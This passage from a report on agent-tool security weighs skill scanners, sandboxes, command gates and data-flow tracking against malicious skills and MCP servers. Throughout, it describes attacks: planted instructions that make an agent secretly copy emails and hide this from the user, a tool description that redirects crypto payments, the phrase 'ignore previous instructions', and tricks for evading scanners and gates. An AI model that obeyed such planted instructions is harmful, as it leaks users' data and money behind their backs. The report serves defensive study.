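A company can also install updates automatically once they have been public for some time. This takes almost no labour. The company hopes that somebody else will find a malicious release first. In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks on software packages and found that eight had lasted less than a week. Only the xz backdoor, at about five weeks, would have outlasted a two-week wait.

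Tools that turn harmful after a sale, or after years of good conduct, can stay undetected for much longer:

| Case | Would a pin to the earlier version have helped? | Would a 14-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | Yes | Probably not, since it stayed in the store for about four months |
| Cyberhaven | Yes | Yes, since the attack lasted about 25 hours |
| ShadyPanda's Clean Master | Yes | No, since it went undetected for roughly a year |
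| postmark-mcp | Yes | Yes, since Koi exposed it after eight days |
| AIR's test skill | No | No |
| A remote server that changes its answers | No | No |

A seven-day wait would have been one day too short to catch the postmark-mcp attack. A longer wait catches more attacks but also leaves known flaws open for longer. In December 2025, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in React, a widely used web library, within hours of its disclosure. A company that waited two weeks to install the corrected version would have been exposed during the most dangerous period.

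Some update tools therefore make an exception for security fixes. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, exempts an update from its waiting period if it fixes a flaw listed in GitHub's advisory database. The exception relies on a separate database because a malicious publisher could label a release "urgent security fix". A skill marketplace would need a similar database and someone to maintain it.

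Waiting before installing a new release can help even if every company does it. Security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, and an honest publisher may notice a release it didn't make, so the wait gives both of them time to discover an attack. Critics object that if every company waited two weeks, the attack might just begin two weeks later, but this assumes that only victims discover attacks. Waiting does little against a publisher who hides the harmful behaviour until after the wait.

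These delays don't help with a remote server, because the user's machine receives no update to hold back. In 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, that could have given an attacker control of more than 3,000 hosted applications. The attacker could then have changed those servers without altering any files on users' machines. Smithery fixed the flaw before any known abuse. An operator who needs a server to stay the same has to run a reviewed copy on its own machines, which is possible only if the publisher makes the program available.

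## Can scanners tell malicious tools from useful ones?

A waiting period protects a company only if somebody examines the new release in the meantime. On a marketplace with tens of thousands of skills, scanners do most of the examining. They can check every upload within minutes, but malicious tools are hard to tell from useful ones, because a password manager and a password thief both read passwords. The two differ in where the passwords go and whether the user agreed.

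### Matching patterns, reading and running

The simplest scanners search a tool's files for patterns that often appear in attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". These scanners are fast and give the same result every time. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, timed ClawHub's rule-based scanner at a twentieth of a second per skill. But a rule matches text regardless of its purpose, and many legitimate programs are installed with a command that downloads and runs a script. VirusTotal works similarly, passing a skill's files to dozens of antivirus engines that mainly compare them with known malware.

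A language model can instead read the whole tool and judge whether it does anything harmful. It can recognise a malicious instruction in unfamiliar wording, or notice that a calculator has no reason to open a network connection. This matters for skills because the harm is usually in the text. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 84.2% of the security problems in malicious skills were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in executable code. But the verdict depends on the model and on what it is asked to look for. According to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), simple prompts are not enough to make sense of the instructions in skills.

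A scanner can also run the tool on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which connections it makes. The machine holds decoy credentials, such as a fake cloud key. Finding the fake key in outgoing traffic is strong evidence of theft, even if the code looked harmless. Zenity (2026) launched a free service that works this way, AI Total, in August. However, running a tool generally takes more effort than reading its code, and it reveals only what the tool does during the test.

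### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues combined all three methods. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which list skills from public GitHub repositories. They then narrowed the collection down:

1. A pattern search, helped by a language model that looked for manipulative instructions, picked out 4,287 suspects.
2. The team ran every suspect in an isolated container with fake credentials, for at most 60 seconds. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
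3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and judged 157 of them malicious.

Most of the other 605 were useful tools whose normal work resembles an attack, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's security.

A single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills, each posing as a known brand. All 85 contained the line "Your credentials, your choice" and installed a script from an outside server. Another 16 skills attacked the agent's instructions without downloading scripts. One told the agent to send a hidden copy of emails to an outside address and never mention it to the user. Liu and colleagues conclude that a marketplace needs separate checks for code and instructions, because either alone would miss many attacks.

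Precision is the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their full process and at most 1.1% for a pattern-matching scanner from Cisco. The two figures come from very different tests. Cisco's scanner was run on the whole collection, where malicious skills were rare, and its precision would reach 1.1% only if it had found all 157 of them.

The 99.6% comes from a set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. The team drew the malicious half from its own 157 and the harmless half from skills that had matched no pattern. The set therefore left out the password managers and security programs that cause many false alarms, and it largely tested whether the process would reproduce its earlier results.

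Running the suspect skills made the alarms much more reliable. About 3.7% of the 4,287 suspects turned out to be malicious, compared with 21% of the 762 that behaved suspiciously when run. About four in five of those 762 were still false alarms, and it took human review to identify them.

### Why 157 became 95

Yang and colleagues later examined the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 to be benign and set the other 28 aside.

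They had sorted the skills by intent as well as by harm, which keeps a careless author from being counted as an attacker. They called a skill "malicious" if someone designed it to compromise its user, "risky" if it had an honest purpose but could still cause damage, and "suspicious" if nobody could establish its purpose, for example because it contained unexplained hidden text.

Liu and colleagues also required signs of intentional abuse, so the two definitions are similar as written. The difference is mostly in how people judge intent from a file. A skill that sends an API key to a server may be logging in to its own service or stealing the key, so the reviewer has to decide who owns the server and whether the user would expect the transfer. Liu and colleagues also had recordings of each skill running, which may have influenced some of their decisions.

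Both marketplaces removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, and the team presents this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. But if Yang and colleagues are right, the removed skills included 34 harmless ones. Maintainers have good reason to remove a skill that security researchers report, even when they aren't sure it is malicious, so removal is weak evidence that it was.

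### How often scanners agree

Scanners often flag different skills, which suggests that they aren't all measuring the same thing. Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners that ClawHub was using on 67,453 skills: VirusTotal, a pattern search, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model to assess instructions and permissions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 were flagged by all three. Agreement between any two scanners was only slightly better than chance.

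Much of the 81.9% figure comes from one scanner, SkillSpector. It flagged nearly half of all skills, including 26,527 of the 29,153 that only one scanner flagged. NVIDIA intends many of these flags as advice about what a skill could do, not as accusations.

The scanners also inspect different things. VirusTotal's antivirus engines are good at finding known malware in the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour. ClawHub combines their results with other information into a single verdict. It rated 206 of the skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Among the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. ClawHub's verdict comes from a language model, so it can't settle which scanner was right.

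A marketplace therefore can't solve the problem by counting how many scanners flag a skill. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would have lost more than half its catalogue. If it had blocked only those that all three flagged, it would have let through at least 192 of the 206 skills it considered malicious.

### Checking the scanners against people

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They first found 276 skills whose files exactly matched the version that the scanners had checked, and took a sample of 180. Two people with experience in software security labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 contained a definite concern that a person should review. The rates below apply to the pool of 276:

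| Scanner | Share of the concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that the reviewers supported |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Pattern search | 21.67% | 74.84% |

The reviewers also found a concern in about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. This weakens the plan to save on staff by having people read only the flagged skills, because the unflagged ones made up 61% of the skills on ClawHub.

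The result may be consistent with that of Pandey and colleagues, who found no missed threats in the 140 skills they checked, because Xiong and Zhang's reviewers were looking more broadly for anything that deserved a person's attention, including privacy and financial concerns. A marketplace could have very little malware and still have many skills that somebody ought to read. The pool was small, and its skills had not changed between March and June, so the rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

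### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. They tested four scanners that marketplaces use and two that they don't. Where a scanner needs a language model, they tried three: Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The table gives each scanner's best overall result:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
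|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | Model reads the files | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with Qwen3.6 | Rules and a model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with GPT-5.4 | Rules and a model | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4 | Model reads the files | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rule-based scanner | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |

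Skill-vetter did best overall, but no marketplace uses it. Among the scanners that marketplaces use, Cisco's did best overall, but it flagged more than one benign skill in six. ClawHub's rules never flagged a benign skill, but they caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. A marketplace can safely block whatever such rules match, as long as it doesn't assume the rest are safe.

Adding a language model helped a lot. Without one, Cisco's scanner missed 63.9% of the malicious skills. But the choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of scanner, and more expensive scans were not reliably more accurate. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised the share of benign skills it flagged from 6.3% to 30.8%, and raised the estimated cost from about $116 to $50,600 per 100,000 skills.

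The same scanner using the same model can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran the four model-based scanners three times each with Qwen3.6. On the skills they had relabelled from Liu and colleagues' collection, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between runs for 64.3% of skills, SkillSpector's for 57.4%, and even skill-vetter's for a third. The overall scores were much steadier because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but a publisher still can't rely on a skill that passes one scan to pass the next.

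These skills were unusually difficult to classify, since even the benign ones had looked malicious to an earlier team. Of the 886 malicious skills in the full comparison, 643 were test cases written by researchers, who often repeated a few types of attack. The scanners generally did better on these than on skills collected from real marketplaces.

### What causes false alarms and misses

Yang and colleagues read 2,790 of the findings behind the false alarms. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or to files on the user's machine. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its API key to ClawCall, the company that had issued the key. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, though usually no attacker could reach it.

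Ordinary instructions caused a further 10%. One skill told the agent not to ask permission before moving to "phase 3" of its task, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to escape the user's control. The same words could appear in a real attack, so a scanner has to work out what phase 3 involves.

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a company's scan of its own tools. The company ran SkillSpector's rules, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scan reported 276 serious findings, and the company had to read all of them to check whether its tools were safe. It found nothing malicious and judged 269 of the findings to be false alarms. Some of the flagged skills quoted "ignore previous instructions" only to warn the agent about it. However, the same rules blocked nine of ten malicious skills that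 the company had planted as a test, so the scanner had some value.

Rule-based scanners miss malicious skills mostly because no rule covers the attack, often because it is written in plain language. In 64.3% to 90.4% of the misses by scanners that use a language model, depending on the scanner, the scanner found the harmful part but let the skill through anyway.

In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses, the model detected the attack but dismissed it. In 92 of those cases, it dismissed the attack because the skill's folder contained no code to carry out the instructions. This is a serious mistake for a skill scanner, since the ClawHavoc attacks relied on this kind of instruction.

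Attackers can also download the open-source scanners and test a skill on them before publishing it. Some malicious skills hide instructions from reviewers, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026). Constantin reported that AIR's test skill passed every scanner AIR tried, and at that point its own files contained nothing to hide. Error rates measured on a fixed set of old skills therefore probably understate how often scanners miss attacks designed to evade them.

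### When most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues found. It uses skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones:

- The scanner catches 93.0% of the 160 malicious skills, or about 149.
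- It wrongly flags 6.3% of the 99,840 benign skills, or about 6,290.
- It raises 6,439 alarms in all, of which 149, or 2.3%, are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner detects, and *f* the share of benign skills that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on the many benign skills. Cisco's scanner catches slightly more of the 160, but its false alarm rate is higher, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

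The result changes completely if malicious skills are more common. The table applies the same scanner to 100,000 skills at four published rates:

| Estimate | Share malicious | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 0.16% | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 0.33% | 307 | 6,279 | 4.7% |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 1.9% | 1,767 | 6,180 | 22% |
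| Koi's first audit of ClawHub, February 2026 | 11.9% | 11,067 | 5,550 | 67% |

The middle two estimates come from security companies. ESET classified more than 3,000 of about 900,000 skills as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills.

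So the same scanner could be right about one alarm in 43 on an ordinary day and two in three during a mass upload such as ClawHavoc. Koi's 11.9% is probably close to a peak, because it was counted at the height of the campaign and many of the skills were near-identical copies. Even so, when a campaign begins, a marketplace could reasonably hide every flagged skill until someone has reviewed it, though the same rule would be unfair to publishers in a quiet month.

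### Why 160 may be too low

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they ran the rest for only a minute. A malicious skill that waits a week, or acts only on a company's production server, would have passed. They also collected their skills in January 2026, before most of the ClawHavoc uploads, and did not include ClawHub.

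The team reread 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects to estimate how many malicious skills it had missed. It classed 1.9% as attacks that the test had failed to catch, which would mean about 78 more malicious skills among the 4,130. It classed another 93.2% as containing dormant triggers, code that runs only under conditions the test didn't create.

If all the dormant skills were malicious, the collection would have held about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4%, and two in five of the example scanner's alarms would be correct. That count is probably much too high, because nobody saw these skills do any harm, and legitimate software contains plenty of code that runs only under certain conditions. Still, a one-minute test leaves a wide range of possible counts, from 157 to about 4,000.

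However, if only 95 of the 157 were malicious, as Yang and colleagues' relabelling suggests, the rate is about 97 per 100,000 and precision falls to 1.4%.

The scanner's 7.0% miss rate is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues later tested skill-vetter on a dataset they had not used before. With Qwen3.6, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%. At that rate, it would catch only 46 of the example's 160 malicious skills.

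### A first filter or a question for the operator

Defenders of scanners can reply that a precision of 2.3% is good enough for a first filter. One person spending 30 minutes on each skill would need 1,250 weeks to read all 100,000, but 80 weeks to read the 6,439 that were flagged. If the miss rate of 7.0% holds, only 11 malicious skills remain among the 93,561 that passed, or about one in 8,400.

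On this view, false alarms are a technical problem that better context will reduce. Yang and colleagues added two sets of instructions to skill-vetter. They told the model not to dismiss an attack merely because the folder contained no code, and explained how to recognise legitimate behaviour, such as logging in to the skill's own service. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set of 150 benign skills fell from about 66 to 9, and missed attacks also fell. Overall accuracy improved in eight of nine tests. The exception was Qwen3.6 on the new dataset, where it still missed most of the attacks.

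Scanning can also take less computation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) uses a very small language model to find the passages that most strongly affect how a skill is processed, and sends only those to a larger model. The researchers scanned about 134,000 skills this way. People then reviewed 359 of the flagged skills and found 131 to be malicious, many of which SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner had missed. The paper reports a precision of 83%, but 131 of 359 is 36%, so the 83% must be based on a different count. Even 36% is far better than 2.3%, but the researchers set the scanner to flag only the clearest cases, so it probably missed other malicious skills.

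More fundamentally, many flagged skills have no single right label. Koc and colleagues describe one that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the user's existing login. ClawHub rated it clean, while SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100. Both results make sense, because the skill does what it is advertised to do, but that involves private conversations. A freelancer may want it and a law firm may forbid it, so a better model would not remove the disagreement.

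The two views apply to different skills. Nobody wants a program that steals passwords, so a marketplace can look for such programs for all its users, and better scanners will find more of them. But these programs are a small part of what scanners flag. ClawHub rated 124 skills suspicious for every one it rated malicious, and whether to allow many of the suspicious ones depends on who is installing them and what else that person's agent can access.

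For these skills, a list of what each one reads, where it sends data and what it installs would be more useful to an operator than a "safe" badge. The operator could compare the list with its own rules, or give those rules to the scanner. It would still need a way to enforce the rules, since a skill that a scanner rates clean may contain instructions to do something the operator forbids.

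## Can limits at run time contain a tool nobody has vetted?

An operator can enforce its own rules when a tool acts, even if nobody has inspected the tool. A marketplace's verdict on a skill is the same for everyone who installs it, but operators' rules differ. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, give the example of oomol, a company whose skills tell the agent to download oomol's installer and run it immediately. The skills are not deceptive, and all of ClawHub's scanners rated them clean. A two-person start-up might allow this, but a bank might well forbid it, because the CIS control on scripts permits only authorised ones and a US government standard restricts software of unknown origin.

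Banks already work this way. They check a customer's identity when the account opens and still screen each transfer afterwards.

A limit also works whatever the publisher intended. If a weather skill can't reach the agent's credentials, it can't leak them, whether its author is a thief, has lost control of their account or has made a mistake. The limit still applies after the publisher releases a new version or rewrites a web page that the skill reads. The operator's work doesn't grow as more tools join the marketplace, because an operator needs limits only for the agents it runs.

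The model's own caution is a poor substitute for runtime limits. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to ten real MCP servers and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents handled. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, and still succeeded 79% of the time against agents that wrote a plan before acting. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but an operator can't know in advance which attacks a model will resist.

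### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules one program can enforce by watching another and stopping it before it breaks them. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and is about to do, not on what it will do later or would have done with different input.

Let σ be one run of the program and Π the set of all its possible runs. A monitor can enforce a policy only if there is a test *p* on single runs that meets three conditions:

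1. The program satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ in Π, so the monitor can judge each run by itself.
2. If *p* is false for the run so far, it stays false however the run continues.
3. If *p*(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps, so there is a definite moment at which to stop the program.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it refuses every message.

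Ordinary access control meets the conditions, because each forbidden operation is a step the monitor can recognise. A promise that a user will eventually get access doesn't, because the access could always still come later. Rules about information flow also fail, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether a different secret would have changed the message, and that can't be determined from a single run.

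Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free, so each offer passes inspection, but comparing the two runs shows that the day offered reveals the kind of appointment. The researchers prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these leaks. None of the six agent-monitoring systems they surveyed compares runs.

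A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule than the operator wants. The ban on sending messages after reading a file stops the program from sending out the file's contents, but it also stops an agent from emailing an invoice to a customer.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents that call tools. A gate can enforce a daily cap on payments exactly, because it only has to add up the amounts. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because it requires recognising personal data, usually with a model that makes mistakes. Once that model makes the best use of the information it has, the operator can reduce missed violations only by blocking more legitimate emails.

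Irreversible actions further limit what a gate can enforce. For example, a gate can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment, because the money has already been sent by the time the confirmation turns out to be missing.

### Manifests and sandboxes

On Android, an app's manifest lists the permissions it may use, and the phone enforces the list. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, apply the same idea to MCP servers:

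1. The publisher supplies a manifest that describes the server and lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network.
2. When the server first runs, the user turns each kind of access into a specific permission, such as read access to one folder or a connection to one website. AgentBound stops if anyone requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list.
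3. AgentBound creates a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access to the user's files or settings, and adds only the permitted ones.
4. It installs the server in the container, then sets up a firewall that blocks every network address except the permitted ones.

Publishers don't have to change their servers, but few supply a manifest, so the researchers had AI models write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed network access and 74% needed to read files, so a manifest that lists only these general kinds of access rules out little. Most of the protection comes from the user naming a particular website or folder.

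The team sent 96 of the generated manifests to the servers' developers and reports that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on the 21 developers who gave a clear answer, 17 of whom accepted the manifest. Four others were still discussing theirs, and 71 never replied. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions matched 28 of them exactly. Most of the differences were permissions the AI had left out, which would make a server fail at some task but wouldn't give it too much access.

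The sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac, and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started. Both delays are short compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

### A maps server limited to one host

Suppose an agent uses an MCP server to look up places on Google Maps. The server needs to connect to one host, maps.googleapis.com, and read one setting, the user's key for Google's service. A malicious version, which Bühler and colleagues took from a public research collection, looks normal but replaces Google's address with the attacker's when the user asks for details of a place. The request would reach the attacker without a sandbox, but AgentBound's firewall blocks it and the lookup fails.

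| What the maps server does | Result when it may contact only Google's host |
|---|---|
| Looks up a restaurant on Google Maps | Allowed |
| Sends the user's search to another address | Blocked |
| Reads the user's login keys | Blocked, because the keys aren't in the container |
| Runs up charges on the user's Google key | Allowed |
| Returns a false address, or text with instructions for the model | Allowed |

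The researchers tested both kinds of blocked access. The last two rows follow from the design, because the firewall checks a request's destination but not its content, and the sandbox doesn't check the server's responses before the model reads them.

A server can therefore do harm through the agent without leaving its own sandbox. One server in the tests tells the time, but its description instructed the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. AgentBound didn't prevent this, because the payment server was still contacting a permitted service. Of the 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight completely and one in part. The other five attacks needed no access beyond what the sandbox allowed.

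AgentBound also can't confine a skill in this way, because the agent itself carries out the skill's instructions. The operator has to sandbox the whole agent, so all the skills in that session share the same limits and credentials.

### Limits on a database server

A limit on network hosts is too coarse for a database, because requests to read a table and to delete it go to the same host. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for databases and found that 81.5% request a more powerful login than their code appears to need. For one server, the recommended login has full administrator rights, although the server only reads three tables.

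MAP, the team's proposed remedy, assigns each server a maximum level of access: read, write or administer. A program outside the server checks each command before it reaches the database. In a demonstration, planted text caused a reporting server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The server's login permitted the deletion. With MAP running and the server limited to reading, the same command never reached the database.

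The check added 28 millionths of a second to an average query but reduced the median number of queries the system could handle by 13.6%. The check doesn't control which tables a server may read. A separate database login with limited rights can do that, and Ma and colleagues consider such logins a strong alternative for companies that can manage them.

### What skill authors declare

SKILL.md has a field where an author may list tools, and it looks like a permission manifest. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose headers they could read listed anything there. Among those 770, the list understated what the skill's files could do in 59% of cases and matched it in only 22%.

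The field gives a skill access to tools without limiting it to those tools. In Claude Code, a listed tool runs without asking the user for confirmation, and the skill can still call unlisted tools. Leaving out tools the skill uses misleads reviewers but keeps the confirmation prompts in place. Listing tools the skill doesn't need removes the prompts for them, and 39% of the 770 skills had this problem. Some skills had both problems. Skill authors also can't use the field to declare that a skill reads credentials.

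On Android, researchers found the opposite error: developers asked for more permissions than their apps needed. Android enforces its permissions, so an app that asks for too few won't work properly, whereas a skill works just as well if its author declares nothing. The database servers that Ma and colleagues studied resemble Android apps, because a database enforces the limits on a login and most of the servers' developers asked for too much access.

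The 59% depends on how accurately a scanner inferred each skill's abilities, mainly by having a language model read the files. Several of the paper's authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner. Test runs gave the result some support. Among the declaring skills, 91 used at least one ability that the field can express, and 54 of those used one they hadn't declared.

An operator that wants a manifest for a skill therefore shouldn't copy the author's list. It can start from what its own task requires, or have someone else derive the list from the skill's files.

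### A gate on each command

Taneja and Weber's gate, called OATS, checks the commands that the agent itself issues, so it covers skills as well as other tools. It works in three steps:

1. The agent chooses a command, and its software passes the command to the gate before running it.
2. The gate assigns the command to one of 33 classes, such as reading credentials, deleting files or running code from the network. If several classes fit, it uses the most severe.
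3. The gate looks up the agent's record for that class of action on that resource, such as one code repository. It then allows the command, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it. For 13 of the classes, including running downloaded code, no record is good enough for automatic approval.

The gate reads only the command, so a skill's reassuring description can't influence the decision. It also uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so the same command always gets the same class until someone updates the rules. A check takes about 68 milliseconds.

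Taneja and Weber ran the classifier on 66,192 skills from ClawHub to find out how often clean skills conflict with common rules. All three scanners and ClawHub's own final review had rated 29,257 of them clean. Of those, 705 (2.4%) contain instructions for the agent to do something that many operators forbid, usually downloading code and running it. Oomol published 506 of the 705, and the other 199 came from 134 other publishers.

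Taneja and Weber read a random sample of 100 of the 705. They confirmed the instruction in 92 and found no sign of malicious intent in any of them. Most of the 705 are therefore probably legitimate skills that break some operators' rules, rather than malware that the scanners missed. But Taneja and Weber used published security controls to infer what operators forbid, and didn't survey any operators.

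### What the agent ran

Reading a skill's documentation doesn't show exactly what an agent will do with it. Taneja and Weber gave Claude Sonnet 5 the documentation for 39 skills and recorded the 144 commands it issued. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation. Another 50, or 34.7%, were of a type that appeared in none of the skill's code examples.

That result is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 commands fell into the gate's general class for ordinary shell commands, and the agent never turned a skill's instructions into something more dangerous than the skill described. The experiment mainly shows that an operator can't approve a skill's commands in advance by copying them from its documentation.

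In another experiment, Sonnet 5 tried to install 53 skills that all the scanners had rated clean but that contained a commonly forbidden instruction. It attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23. However, the gate's own classifier apparently decided which actions counted as forbidden, so a dangerous command that it failed to recognise would not have been counted.

Taneja and Weber's other tests suggest that such misses are possible. They rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that didn't change their effect, and the gate recognised an average of 52% across the eight. It did worst when the harm came from several commands in sequence, none of them dangerous alone. They say the gate isn't designed to withstand an attacker who tries to evade its rules.

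Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which sells the gate, and they didn't compare it with any competing product. They did publish the record of every command from the experiments and a list of defects they had found in their own software.

### Tracking where data came from

Ting Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested two systems that check each tool call against a list of what the user has granted. On 24 live tasks, attackers reached their goal four times without the checks and never with them. But Liu notes that such checks can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary message to a permitted destination, and that strict grants can also block legitimate variations on a task.

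Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A confidentiality label records how sensitive the data is, so that it doesn't reach anyone not allowed to see it. An integrity label records how trustworthy the source is, so that text from a stranger doesn't determine whether the agent makes a payment.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this approach to agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it uses two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a customer's support ticket and send the summary to a colleague:

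1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, requests a summary and sends it. The planning model never reads the ticket.
2. CaMeL runs the program and labels the ticket with its origin and with who may receive it.
3. A second model reads the ticket and writes the summary. This model has no tools.
4. Before the program sends the summary, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy for the messaging tool.

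If the ticket contains an instruction to upload the company's logs, the second model may read it but can't carry it out, because the planning model wrote the program before either model had read the ticket, and the program has no upload step. The ticket can still cause a false summary. It could also change where the message goes if the program takes the address from the ticket, which is the kind of problem the policy check in step 4 is meant to catch.

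*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an attacker can still get secrets out in a message that looks plausible. CaMeL can refuse to send the message because, unlike a sandbox, it tracks where the contents came from.

CaMeL offers less protection against a malicious publisher, because the planning model takes the tool descriptions it reads as trusted input. A poisoned description could lead it to add a harmful step to the program. The problem is worse with skills, because their purpose is to give the agent instructions. To use an unvetted tool with CaMeL, an operator would have to rewrite the tool's description or rely on the policies to block any harmful step.

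### The cost of tracking data

CaMeL uses separate policies for each tool, and *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on somebody writing those policies correctly and completely. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that the policies apply at one moment in a session and can't easily express a rule about the whole session.

Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The coordinator included text from the database in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. A malicious line in the database then caused the messaging agent to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

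The team's solution is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. On its benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the new method. Protecting each agent individually therefore seems to stop most attacks in practice, even though it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

These systems also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks. *APPA* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against its system, which completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Similar agents without the limits completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

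Newer designs have reduced this drawback. With policies enforced, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL on a set of tests that simulates the messaging service Slack. The system lets the model that handles untrusted data use tools, but restricts them once the model has read that data.

### Harm within the permitted limits

The unofficial Postmark server that copied users' emails to its publisher would probably have got past all three kinds of limit. It had to contact Postmark to do its job, and the copies went through the same service, so a firewall limited to that host would have let them through. The agent's request named the right recipient and the server's code added the extra one afterwards, so neither a gate on the agent's actions nor CaMeL would have found anything wrong. To catch the copying, a control would have had to inspect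 the outgoing message after it left the server, much as MAP inspects database commands.

The money-radar skill caused a different kind of harm. A firewall could have blocked the website that held its list of paid links, but a user who wanted the skill to work would have allowed the site. The skill then only had to influence the agent's advice. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their gate can detect harm only if it involves a forbidden action, and they recommend using it alongside scanners, which can at least read the skill's instructions.

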